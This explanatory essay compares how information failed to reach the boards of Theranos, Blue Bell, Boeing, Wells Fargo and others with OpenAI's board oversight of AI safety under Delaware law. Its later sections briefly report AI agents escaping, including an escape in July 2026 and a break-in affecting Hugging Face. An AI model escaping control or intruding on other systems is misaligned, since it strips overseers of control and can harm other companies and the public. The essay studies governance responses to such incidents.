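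Stumpf resigned in October 2016, and executives lost more than $180 million in pay. In 2018 the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing until it improved its board oversight and risk control. The restriction lasted until 2025.

### When a report did reach the board

McDonald's is a more encouraging example. In November 2019 its board dismissed the chief executive, Steve Easterbrook, over a relationship with an employee. He said there had been no others, and a search of his company phone found none. In July 2020 an employee anonymously reported another relationship. McDonald's then sued Easterbrook, alleging that investigators had searched the company's email server and found evidence of three. He later returned pay and stock worth about $105 million.

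The employee's report worked because the directors could check it against records that Easterbrook did not control. But he had already left the company, so the employee had less to fear than someone accusing a serving chief executive would. It is also much easier to establish whether a relationship took place than whether a safety test was adequate.

Stockholders separately sued the directors for ignoring wider problems with sexual harassment at McDonald's. The court dismissed that claim because the board had tried to improve the workplace, Bloomberg Law reports. The directors' efforts had not solved the problem, but the duty of oversight only requires directors to respond in good faith.

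### How OpenAI's 2023 board compares

The table sets the four companies beside OpenAI, using the main problem that came to light at each.

| Company | What directors did not know | Where the information stopped | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theranos | How little its own machines could do | A director heard warnings but believed the chief executive | A newspaper and government inspectors |
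| Blue Bell | Repeated signs of listeria | Managers, who had no duty to report them to the board | A fatal outbreak |
| Boeing | The dangers of MCAS | Managers, whose safety reviews did not go to the board | Two crashes |
| Wells Fargo | The scale of dismissals | The division's leaders | A newspaper, a lawsuit and regulators |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Gaps and disputes in safety review | Senior managers, whose safety body did not report to the board | A director's request for paperwork, employees and executives |

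OpenAI's 2023 board most resembles Boeing's before the crashes. Safety was central to both companies, and both had people who reviewed it, but neither board seems to have routinely received their findings. Managers chose what to pass on, as they did at Blue Bell.

OpenAI's outside directors did better by discovering several of the problems before any disaster and acting when Sutskever and Murati brought them evidence. Shultz and Boeing's directors heard warnings but accepted their chief executives' reassurances. However, OpenAI's directors acted before checking some of Sutskever's claims, while Wells Fargo's directors spent months gathering information about an executive they already doubted. A board that receives regular, reliable reports is less likely to make either mistake.

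The boards in these cases also tended to trust the executives who kept them uninformed. Shultz trusted Holmes over his grandson, and Boeing's directors trusted Muilenburg after 189 people had died. That weakens the OpenAI board's argument that its good relations with Altman are evidence that he keeps it informed. Trust may well have encouraged some executives to share more, but cases where it did would be much less likely to end up in court.

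A recent Delaware case suggests that OpenAI's 2023 board was legally entitled to dismiss a chief executive for resisting oversight. In 2025 the directors of the supermarket chain Market Basket dismissed its chief executive, Arthur T. Demoulas, who accused them of acting in bad faith to help his sisters. Vice Chancellor Travis Laster upheld the dismissal, writing that three directors had "rationally concluded" that Demoulas's "longstanding resistance to board oversight" was among the threats to the company, according to *Attorneys reflect on Delaware court’s backing of Market Basket CEO firing* (2026).

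But OpenAI's main obstacle was probably employee opposition rather than the law. When Market Basket first dismissed Demoulas, in 2014, protests by employees and customers brought him back within about two months. In 2025 the directors first put him on leave while lawyers investigated, and the dismissal held. OpenAI's directors skipped that step. An open investigation might have failed too, but it would have given employees some time to learn the reasons before choosing a side.

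### Where the comparison with OpenAI fails

No court has found that OpenAI committed fraud like Theranos's, and none of the episodes the 2023 directors complained about led to deaths or to harm on Wells Fargo's scale. The Hugging Face break-in was a failure that affected another company, but it was not a disaster like the 737 MAX crashes. The other firms' cases help explain how information fails to reach a board, but they are not evidence that OpenAI will end the same way.

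OpenAI's directors also have a harder question to answer, because there is no settled way to test an advanced AI model. A laboratory can detect listeria, and Wells Fargo only had to count the people it had dismissed. Some remedies at other companies got existing facts to the board. At OpenAI, that would deal with a skipped review or an escaped agent, but not with a danger that nobody knows how to measure.

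The OpenAI Foundation's mission doesn't require its directors to weigh safety against stockholders' profits, so they have less reason than Boeing's directors to put production schedules ahead of safety. But stockholders brought the Boeing and Blue Bell cases, and the Foundation has no stockholders. An attorney general, or in some cases another director, can act against a nonprofit's directors, but no investor with money at stake is likely to examine the board's minutes. The PBC's stockholders could sue its directors on the company's behalf, but they would usually have to show that a failure of oversight had cost the company money, and an AI model could harm the public without doing that.

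### Whether OpenAI's directors would meet the test today

OpenAI now has a board committee responsible for safety, which Blue Bell and Boeing lacked. Kolter has testified that the committee reviews releases and has delayed some of them. A plaintiff would therefore find it very difficult to argue that the directors made no effort to stay informed.

A more recent Delaware ruling, about the drug company Teligent, suggests that receiving some reports is not always enough to meet a board's legal duty. According to an article on the legal site Mondaq, the court allowed a claim against directors to proceed because managers could decide whether and when to report on compliance. OpenAI's published plan for handling safety incidents has a similar weakness, since it does not require anyone to tell the SSC about them. But the SSC reviews releases, which is more than Teligent's board appears to have done,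 so OpenAI's directors would probably still win a similar case. They could meet their legal duty while knowing very little about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

The Teligent court dismissed a separate claim that the directors had ignored warnings from the Food and Drug Administration. The warnings had reached the board, but the allegations suggested that the directors were not fully informed of how serious the warnings were. Poor information can help directors defend against such a claim, which gives a cautious board a reason not to ask too much. Directors can also be sued for having no reporting system at all, but that risk only partly offsets the incentive.

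OpenAI's directors can no longer rely on that defense for escapes like the one in July 2026. The SSC oversaw the investigation, and the company has published a detailed account of the warnings its staff missed. If agents escape again in a similar way, a court could ask what the directors did after the first escape, as Zurn asked about the months between Boeing's two crashes.
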